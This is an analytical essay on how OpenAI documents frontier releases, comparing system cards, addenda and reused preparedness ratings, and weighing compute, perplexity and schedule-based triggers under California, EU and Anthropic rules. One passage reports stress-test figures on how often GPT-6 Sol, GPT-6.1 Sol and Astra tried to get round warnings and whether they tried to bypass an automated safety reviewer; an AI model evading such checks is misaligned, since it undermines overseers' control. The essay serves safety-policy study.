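Even a large and certain gap would not show that a pro model had crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI defines High and Critical by what a model enables people to do, such as making a known biological weapon, and no score on a general index corresponds to either level. A model could gain two points entirely from better mathematics without becoming more useful to an attacker, or become much better at virology while its total hardly moved, because biology is a small part of what general benchmarks measure. Public benchmarks also normally test the model on sale, which may refuse dangerous questions, whereas OpenAI tries to measure what the model could do if it almost never refused. GPT-5's mini was better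 than the full model at attacking a simulated network, and a general ranking that placed the mini lower would not have revealed this.

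## What addenda and reused system cards contain

OpenAI builds many of its releases on earlier ones, and the documents it publishes for them range from short addenda to full system cards. It wrote a short addendum to the GPT-5 system card for GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and a full card for GPT-5.4 Thinking four months later. Readers can tell from the title whether a document is an addendum or a full card, but they can't tell whether OpenAI retested the new model in the Tracked Categories or assumed that the earlier model's results still held.

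### Fourteen releases and three practices

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has usually written a full new system card for each new model. Sometimes it writes a shorter addendum or update instead. In some of these it reports new preparedness tests, and in others it reuses the parent model's results for at least one Tracked Category. The table covers 14 releases between November 2025 and November 2026. "Biology" includes chemistry, and a dash means the finding was left open.

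| Date | Release | Document | Tracked Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Addendum, relying partly on GPT-5 | High in biology carried over; the other two tested and below High |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Update, unassigned | High in biology |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Full card | High in cybersecurity |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Full card | Tested; High in biology and cybersecurity |
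| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Full card | Tested; High in biology and cybersecurity |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Full card | High in biology and cybersecurity |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Full card | Tested; High in biology and cybersecurity |
| Aug 2026 | New versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Update with fresh tests | Tested; High in biology and cybersecurity |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Full card | Tested; Critical in cybersecurity |
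| Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | None known | – |
| 7 Oct 2026 | New versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Update, unassigned | – |
| 26 Oct 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum, unassigned | – |
| 30 Oct 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Addendum with fresh tests | Tested in all three |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Full card | Tested in all three |

OpenAI wrote a full card for seven of these releases and reported new tests in a shorter document for two, the August versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-Rosalind-6. It relied on the parent model for GPT-5.1, though only in biology. Three more short documents remain unclassified because OpenAI uses titles such as "update" and "addendum" whether or not it has repeated every test. GPT-6.1 Sol appears to have no such document.

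Even a short document can be thorough. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* explains that the company ran the ordinary safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and the capability tests at maximum effort, to find an upper bound on capability. It then kept the safeguards from the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for life-science research and lists eight biological tests, including troubleshooting virology experiments and predicting how coronaviruses enter cells. It also has sections on cybersecurity and self-improvement.

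Some full system cards contain less than others. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called that model family's card "a light read" compared with Anthropic's. It still contains much that a short addendum lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how results change with the amount of reasoning a model does, and reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks.

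The count starts too late to include the 2025 addenda on GPT-4o's image generation, the coding agent Codex and the o3 version of Operator. It also leaves out the Codex models before GPT-5.3-Codex, and pro settings such as o3-pro, for which OpenAI pointed readers to an existing card. More seriously, a list built mainly from documents will miss releases that have none, as it would have missed GPT-4.1.

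OpenAI also revises cards after publishing them. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to web pages, OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card one day after release with information on API safeguards. OpenAI rewrote a chapter of the GPT-5.4 card seven weeks after launch, and in August it added new security results to the GPT-5.6 card. These revisions are useful, but someone who read a card on launch day could easily miss them.

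### What OpenAI measured for GPT-5.1

In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI reported new results mainly for everyday harms. It tested whether the models produced hateful, sexual or violent content, how well they resisted jailbreaks and how they handled harmful requests that included images. It had recently added tests for conversations with people who show signs of delusion or mania, and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It also ran small trials on live traffic to estimate how often bad responses occurred.

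The addendum contains quite a lot of information about ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users, including some unfavorable results. On prepared conversations, both models did slightly worse than their predecessors at avoiding emotional dependence, and GPT-5.1 Thinking also did worse on self-harm prompts with images. In the live trials, however, GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on emotional dependence, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result.

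The choice of predecessor also affected how good the new model looked. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in every category of prepared conversation, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI published both comparisons. If it had published only the August one, readers would not have seen that users who already had the October version were getting a model that was slightly worse in those areas.

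OpenAI gave no scores for severe harm. It carried over the High rating in biology without mentioning any new tests, and it summarized its tests in the other two categories in one sentence.

OpenAI repeated its tests only in the two categories where GPT-5 had been below High. This was sensible, because wrongly carrying over a "below High" finding may lead OpenAI to release a dangerous model without safeguards, while wrongly carrying over a High finding usually leaves the new model with safeguards it didn't need. However, OpenAI published almost nothing about the results.

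OpenAI has carried its High rating for biology from one model to the next. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said the rating was a precaution, as it had been for ChatGPT agent, and was not based on definitive evidence. It kept the rating for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI cited GPT-5.2 as the precedent, but this time it also reported new assessments.

Repeating a High finding keeps the safeguards in place, but it doesn't show how close a model is to Critical. OpenAI needs tests aimed at Critical to show that. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published a year after the GPT-5.1 addendum, list biological tests for High and Critical separately.

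### How the Codex line reached High

OpenAI's Codex models are versions of its main models adapted for programming. Finding and exploiting software flaws takes many of the same skills as programming, so cybersecurity is the category where a Codex model is most likely to differ from the model it is based on. The first was GPT-5-Codex, followed by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

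Scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text, had been rising quickly before then. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said capabilities had increased significantly in recent releases, particularly because models could work on their own for longer, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

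OpenAI published the GPT-5.1 addendum that same month. Its finding that GPT-5.1 had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity may well have been right, because GPT-5.1 was not the coding model. A score on a capture-the-flag hacking test is also not the threshold. According to TechInformed, a model can reach High by developing working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) against well-defended systems. Still, anyone who read only the addendum would not have learned that a model with the same version number had scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 on such a test.

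GPT-5 scored 27% in cybersecurity testing, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model in the same series from three months later, reached 76%. OpenAI relied on GPT-5's results for GPT-5.1's biology rating. Doing the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cybersecurity rating would have seemed reasonable, given how closely related the models were, but it would have understated the newer model's capability. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's record for repeating automated tests on derivatives, at least in the field where the extra training is likely to matter.

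On 10 December, four weeks after OpenAI published the addendum, Axios reported that the company was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" in cybersecurity. In effect, OpenAI could no longer assume that a new model was too weak to need cybersecurity tests.

### Whether the tests caught the rise in time

OpenAI gave the warning about two months before GPT-5.3-Codex, which it then treated as High as a precaution. Testing each step worked if "in time" means before anyone could show that a model had reached High. OpenAI noticed the rise, said publicly where it was heading, and applied safeguards while still unsure whether the model had reached that level.

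Before February, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex without treating either as High in cybersecurity. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, so starting with that model was a judgement. OpenAI's models could have reached the threshold one release earlier or later. The precaution reduced the risk of releasing a High model without treating it as one, but couldn't remove that risk, because OpenAI still had to decide when to start taking precautions.

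Scores on the capture-the-flag test were also approaching the maximum. Between August and November the score rose by 49 points, or about 16 points a month. At that rate, a model would have reached 100% about six weeks later. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached the top of the scale on OpenAI's hacking challenges. A company that tests every release can still miss the next rise in capability if its tests have become too easy.

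OpenAI first applied its High cybersecurity rating to a specialised coding model in February, then extended it to the rest of its range over about five months. GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, which OpenAI based on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) extended the rating to a fast model for the first time. By July, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient.

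The Codex line reached High before the general-purpose models did, which is evidence against the idea that derivatives are copies of a model OpenAI already understands. Codex gave early warning of what the general-purpose models would soon be able to do, and OpenAI would have lost some of that warning if it had tested Codex models less closely because they were derivatives.

A similar change followed in the summer. In the full GPT-5.6 card, published on 9 July, OpenAI repeated the High findings from June's limited-preview card and found that the models did not reach Critical in cybersecurity. In August, it said that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. The July finding was about different models and may have been entirely correct. But in both cases, only about a month separated a reassuring finding about one model from a warning about what might come next, so a finding carried over from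 even a recent parent model can be unreliable.

### A cheaper model close to a Critical one

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in late September 2026, one day after it abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says the model "nearly matches" GPT-6 Astra's intelligence at agentic coding, computer use and professional work, for a fifth of the price.

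OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers because the model is Critical in that area, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a model that costs a fifth as much has nearly the same abilities, people need to know whether OpenAI also found it Critical and whether it has the same restrictions.

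The benchmark results support OpenAI's claim fairly well. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and came within 2.1 points of it on a computer-use test. On a test of scientific work, GPT-6.1 Sol more than doubled the score of its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, but Astra still led with 68.1%.

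OpenAI also published safety results at launch. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.3% of a stress test for safe computer use, compared with 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.4% for Astra. It tried to get round warnings in 23.5% of cases, compared with 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 17.4% for Astra. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying it saw no attempts to bypass an automated safety reviewer. These results are encouraging about whether the model stays within its limits, but they don't measure how much it could help someone attack a computer network.

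No system card or addendum for GPT-6.1 Sol has turned up, although one may exist. OpenAI's launch post has a section on deploying the model safely, but neither Digital Trends nor Hindustan Times reports a preparedness rating for the model. OpenAI may have run the full set of tests and found the model well below Critical, but the launch coverage doesn't show whether it did.

That finding would be plausible. OpenAI considers a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against such targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A model could match Astra on ordinary programming and still be unable to do either. Some evidence suggests that models differ mainly on long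 tasks. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security lab Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol slightly better than GPT-5.5 at offensive work, particularly on longer and more complex hacking tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol might fall behind Astra on the same kind of task.

However, GPT-6.1 Sol was cheaper on the scientific test, at $5.47 a task compared with $23.80 for Astra. Astra would be the cheaper way to get a correct answer only if GPT-6.1 Sol solved fewer than about 16% of the tasks. That threshold may not apply to hacking, and a lower price doesn't help with a problem that the cheaper model can never solve.

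OpenAI had handled a similar case differently that summer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. OpenAI then gave Terra its own ratings in the GPT-5.6 card and adapted the safeguards to each model in the family. For instance, Sol and Terra had new classifiers that monitor the model as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer, but OpenAI did not mention them for Luna. A cheaper model may therefore have different safeguards from the flagship, which is another reason to state which safeguards GPT-6.1 Sol has.

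The time between the release of a flagship and a cheaper model of similar capability also shrank, from nine weeks between the GPT-5.5 card and the GPT-5.6 Terra preview to about four weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and "competitive" and "nearly matches" are OpenAI's own descriptions of the cheaper models. If the pattern continues, OpenAI will have less time to learn how people misuse a flagship before a model almost as capable is on sale for much less.

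On 7 October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on new versions of those two models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The November card for GPT-6.2 covers both Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews that card's sections on biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

GPT-6.1 Sol therefore looks like an exception. OpenAI may have planned a joint card for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, like the one it later wrote for GPT-6.2, and been left without an obvious place to report Sol's results when it dropped Astra. This is a guess, and OpenAI could still have published an addendum.

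### What decides between a card and an addendum

OpenAI's stated reasons don't explain why some models get a full system card and others only an addendum or update. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI called the safety measures "largely the same" as for GPT-5, and it used the same phrase for GPT-5.2 in *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). It described the approach for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant as "similar to previous models in this series", but published full cards for both.

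The size of the capability change explains some of OpenAI's choices about system cards, but not all of them. OpenAI reported a significant increase in cybersecurity capability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long, with the preparedness chapter starting on page 71. GPT-5.6 also got a full card, though the size of its improvement depends on who measured it. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 "a meaningful step up" in cybersecurity, but on Irregular's tests the GPT-5.6 flagship was only slightly better than GPT-5.5 at offensive security. GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have got no card, even though it more than doubled its predecessor's score on a scientific test.

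Names are not a much better guide to whether a release gets its own card. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got additions to the GPT-5 card, while GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 got their own cards, though all five are numbered as updates to GPT-5. GPT-6.1 Terra got an addendum and GPT-6.2 a full card. Names seem to matter only when they stay the same. OpenAI published updates when it replaced versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models without renaming them.

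The record better fits a different rule: OpenAI writes a full card when a release includes its new main model or when a type of model reaches a threshold for the first time. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 got full cards as new main models. Full cards also went to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model treated as High in cybersecurity; GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model treated that way; GPT-5.5 Instant, the first fast one; and Astra, the first model to be Critical. The four shorter documents since August 2026 cover revised versions, a cheaper model and a specialist one.

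This rule fits 11 of the 14 releases, but that is limited evidence because the rule was derived from the same 14 cases and OpenAI has never stated it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 don't fit, since both were new main models. They are the two earliest releases in the table, so OpenAI may have changed its practice in early 2026. A California law that requires reports on new and "substantially modified" frontier models took effect that January and may have contributed to any change. The third exception is GPT-6.1 Sol, which was neither the main model nor known to have reached a new threshold. Under the rule, it should have had an addendum, as GPT-6.1 Terra did four weeks later.

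## Whether a fixed threshold would decide better

OpenAI and most of its critics argue about how well the company applies its own label. Another position is that a report should be due whenever a measurable quantity passes a fixed number, without the company having to apply a label. For GPT-4.5, Mowshowitz suggested automatically counting any model as frontier if it used more computation than its predecessors. Lawmakers in California, the European Union and New York also chose training computation. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different number, based on how well a model predicts text, for setting limits on development.

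A number can replace judgement only if outsiders can check it and it rises with the danger. Training computation meets neither condition well, because OpenAI doesn't publish the figures and has made models more dangerous in ways that barely raise them.

### California's line at 10²⁶ operations

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (TFAIA), also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. The developer must count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model qualifies as a frontier model even though neither stage exceeded the threshold on its own.

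A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including OpenAI, must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in a system card. The deadline improves on section 5.2 of the Preparedness Framework, which sets none. The duty also applies whether or not the company thinks a deployment is "major".

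Because the count is cumulative, however, the threshold can only separate one family of models from another. Once a base model has passed 10²⁶ operations, every model OpenAI makes by training it further also passes, including a version with a slightly friendlier tone. Whether a release needs a report then depends on whether it counts as "new" or "substantially modified", and the act does not define "substantially". OpenAI made most of the disputed releases in its record by changing a model it already had.

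Distilled models raise the opposite problem. A distilled model's own training run is much smaller and may stay well below 10²⁶ operations, even if the result is nearly as capable as the original model. California's act does not mention distillation. New York's legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and that version covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It comes into force on 1 January 2027.

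### The European presumption

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. If a developer uses more than that to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission decides whether the argument is good enough. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The act's recitals also count computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the total includes at least part of the computation used for distillation.

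The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has agreed to follow, exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already fully assessed. For a new model to qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause severe harm. The model must also score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference in design or safeguards that could raise the risk.

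This is the argument from marginal risk with useful conditions attached. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not have met them with GPT-5 as the reference model, because it scored almost three times as high as GPT-5 on capture-the-flag exercises. GPT-5.1 might have met them, but OpenAI published no scores to show it.

### How OpenAI applies the laws

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) describes how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers any model that counts as a frontier model under the TFAIA or as a general-purpose model with systemic risk under the EU AI Act, so in principle its scope does not depend on which models OpenAI itself calls "frontier". Because the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, the law can require OpenAI to report on a model that the company considers too weak for its own framework.

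The FGF also covers much smaller harms, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in losses would be well above that level but far below the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework.

The FGF also brings back a risk that version 2 stopped tracking, now called harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release is often better than testing beforehand. A lead in persuasion like the one GPT-4.5 had over OpenAI's other models could therefore fall within the document's scope without leading to a test before launch.

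For each model in scope, OpenAI writes a Safety and Security Model Report, which also serves as the transparency report under California's law. It also publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting" at launch. The company has to record why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Mowshowitz had asked for almost the same thing, but he wanted the assumptions published, and OpenAI promises only to document them.

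After launch, OpenAI updates the report on a model sold in the EU if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Further training, a new integration or a serious incident could undermine it. OpenAI also checks reports every six months and may run lighter tests on updated models. It can skip a six-monthly update if a more capable model is less than a month away, under an exemption in the Code of Practice.

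That exemption could apply to nearly half of these checks. Between GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI released a new main model every 64 days on average, so a check due on a random date in that period would have had about a 30-in-64 chance of falling less than a month before the next main model. The six-monthly interval suits this pace even less, because OpenAI has usually released two or three newer main models by the time a model is six months old.

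### What "substantially" and "materially" leave open

The FGF's page on model reporting uses "materially" five times, to qualify the basis for accepting risk, the effects of further training, the effects of new integrations, the need for a six-monthly update, and the trigger for lighter tests. OpenAI gives no figure for any of them. A five-point gain on a virology test might be material for a model just short of a threshold and trivial for one far below it, so a single figure would be hard to choose. OpenAI could still give a figure for each test, as it already does for the scores that would suggest High capability.

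The European Commission has set a numerical threshold for a similar term. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that means more than 10²⁵. The rule is clear, but it does not apply to a developer's changes to its own models. It would also be a poor guide to danger if it did, because a company can teach a model to find software flaws with a small fraction of the computation it took to teach the model to write.

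The legal texts leave open much the same question as OpenAI's own framework: how much a model has to change before it needs a new report. But the law lets someone outside the company challenge OpenAI's answer. Only OpenAI's leadership and board can overrule a narrow reading of "frontier model" in the Preparedness Framework, whereas California's attorney general can sue over a narrow reading of "substantially modified" in the TFAIA and ask for up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI would then have to explain its reading to a judge it did not appoint, though the judge might agree with it.

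It is hard for an outsider to bring such a case to the attorney general's attention because the TFAIA does not make developers publish how much computation they used. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting all the computation used on the models it came from. If it did, OpenAI had to publish its risk assessment by launch day in September 2026. The act did not apply if the model took fewer, perhaps because OpenAI distilled it from something larger.

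### A bigger training run and a weaker model

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. It thought OpenAI had found that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller base model gave better results than another enormous pretraining run. OpenAI has published neither total, so the estimate is an outside inference, but it fits the company's statement that GPT-4.5 was its largest model.

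OpenAI rated GPT-4.5, the model with the larger training run, no higher than Medium in any preparedness category, but six months later it treated GPT-5 as High in biology. A rule that required the closest scrutiny for the largest training run would have selected the wrong model. If the legal threshold fell between the two models' training compute totals, OpenAI would have had to send California a report on GPT-4.5 but not on GPT-5.

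Someone who favours compute thresholds could reply that a threshold only has to be low enough that every dangerous model is above it, and doesn't have to rank models. Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is probably low enough for OpenAI's models, since outside estimates put even the original GPT-4 above it. The rule also covers models that pose little danger, and more of them each year as computation gets cheaper. That seems acceptable if the duty is to run automated tests and publish two pages, but it would not be if the duty were a months-long laboratory trial.

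Even a low threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. California has partly planned for this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether the state should change the definitions.

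### Anthropic's multiple and its replacement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, used to require a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Unlike the doubling in OpenAI's beta framework, the compute rule had a fixed starting point, the last fully assessed model. If each later model has 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before, the third is the first to pass the threshold, at 5.83 times the starting point, and gets the assessment.

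Anthropic chose six months as a rough allowance for everything that effective compute misses, and it used calendar time because it had no better measure. Capabilities can change a lot in that time. The entire jump in hacking scores from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have fallen within a six-month window that began with GPT-5's assessment.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this trigger with Risk Reports, which cover its models together and come out every three to six months. A company on a fixed schedule does not have to decide whether a minor release deserves its own report, because the next scheduled one will cover it. But customers may use a model for months before that report appears, so Anthropic promises an additional discussion when it deploys a model "significantly more capable" than those already covered. People could argue about that phrase as easily as about "frontier model",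 though a narrow reading would only delay the report.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that takes account of efficiency. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that techniques such as fine-tuning mostly draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore compare models by how well they predict text they have not seen. OpenAI adopted the idea eight days later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

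A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next, so lower scores are better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, these scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

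Pachocki connects these seemingly small differences with large changes in what models can do. According to the same article, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appear below 0.8. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, long-standing mathematical questions began to be solved one after another. He expects more such abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%, but does not know what they will be or whether OpenAI's tests would detect them.

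That last point is the best argument for such a threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assesses whether a model might reach High in one of three categories it has already identified. A company that relies on this assessment could miss a danger outside those categories. A general measure might at least alert developers that a model is beyond the range they are familiar with. Perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency, which is why a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, thought it much better than computation alone.

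OpenAI wants to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A developer that reached a threshold would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further, and the first check would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. He also did not specify the milestone for passing the limit, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

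The proposal is about when developers should hold back, and nobody at OpenAI has suggested using it to decide which releases get a system card. It is still worth trying for that purpose, because OpenAI has published its scores but not its computation.

### What the published scores leave out

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz found from OpenAI's graph that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score, though they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. He concluded that, except for GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025 had come from reasoning and other training after the first stage. The scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

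Perplexity is therefore misleading about GPT-4.5 in the same way as training computation. It ranks the model level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology and cybersecurity, and clearly ahead of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI treated as High in biology. A company that had tested only models with a better perplexity score than GPT-4 would have missed almost everything that made its products dangerous before 2026.

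Pachocki acknowledges the problem in a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. He notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering, greatly increases what the model can do without lowering its perplexity. He also warns that nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, since some text is unpredictable. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will mean larger gains in intelligence.

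This would cause trouble for any rule based on fixed steps. If the floor is 0.50, a fall from 0.91 to 0.80 removes 27% of the error that a model could still avoid, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.59 removes 55%. If a developer had to write a new report at each fall of 0.11, each report would cover a larger share of the remaining avoidable error than the last.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, a model that scores 0.95 with tokens that average five bytes (roughly five letters) predicts text better than one that scores 0.80 with tokens that average four, even though its score per token is worse. The first needs 0.27 bits of information per byte of text, and the second needs 0.29. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte for this reason. His company already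 had the same tokenizer as OpenAI and used the same test text with OpenAI's permission, so it could place its MAI-2 Base at 0.819, near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of tokens may distort even OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for its switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the series would understate progress after GPT-4. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on.

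Researchers at Google DeepMind also objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. The score is an even weaker measure of safety, because it doesn't distinguish a model that has become better at predicting poetry from one that has become better at predicting exploit code.

### Five releases under four triggers

The table applies these triggers to five releases from earlier sections. Most of the entries are hypothetical, because the TFAIA was in force only for GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's rule never bound OpenAI. "Over" means above the computation threshold, whether or not the law would require a new report. The perplexity column shows whether the base model was clearly better than GPT-4's.

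| Release | California, 10²⁶ | EU, 10²⁵ | Anthropic's former rule | Better perplexity than GPT-4 | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Unpublished; probably over | Almost certainly over | Probably met on compute | Yes | Full card |
| GPT-4.1 | Unknown | Unpublished; probably over | Unknown; depends on the baseline | Probably not | No card |
| o3-pro | Same total as o3, unpublished | Same total as o3, probably over | Not met; no new training and two months after o3 | Same score as o3 | Reference to o3's card |
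| GPT-5.1 | Unknown | Unpublished; probably over | Compute unknown; three months after GPT-5 | Probably not | Addendum |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Unknown | Unpublished; probably over | Compute unknown; about six months after GPT-5 | Probably, if it used the improved base | Full card, High in cybersecurity |

The California column tells an outsider almost nothing. The entry for GPT-4.5 is supported by a forum commenter's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and there is no comparable evidence for the other models. OpenAI could easily complete the column by marking each model "over" or "under", without revealing how it trained any of them.

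The European column has the fewest doubtful entries, but its threshold helps least in deciding which releases need a new assessment. If all five models exceed the threshold, the law covers them all, and the developer still has to work out which changes were large enough for a new assessment. The Commission's guidelines go further for models that share a first training run, treating later development by the same company as part of one model's lifecycle. If GPT-5.1 came from the same run as GPT-5, European law would call for an updated report on an existing model, much as OpenAI wrote an addendum to an existing card.

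The result of applying Anthropic's former rule to GPT-4.1 depends heavily on which earlier model is the baseline. The rule would not have required an assessment if the baseline were GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had tested at length, because GPT-4.1 came out less than seven weeks later and was probably much smaller. If the baseline were GPT-4o, an assessment would have been required because more than six months had passed since OpenAI published that model's card in August 2024.

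A perplexity threshold would flag GPT-4.5 and probably GPT-5.3-Codex. Flagging GPT-5.3-Codex would be a notable success, because it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. But that is only one case, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's scores on the hacking exercises had jumped before the perplexity scores began to improve.

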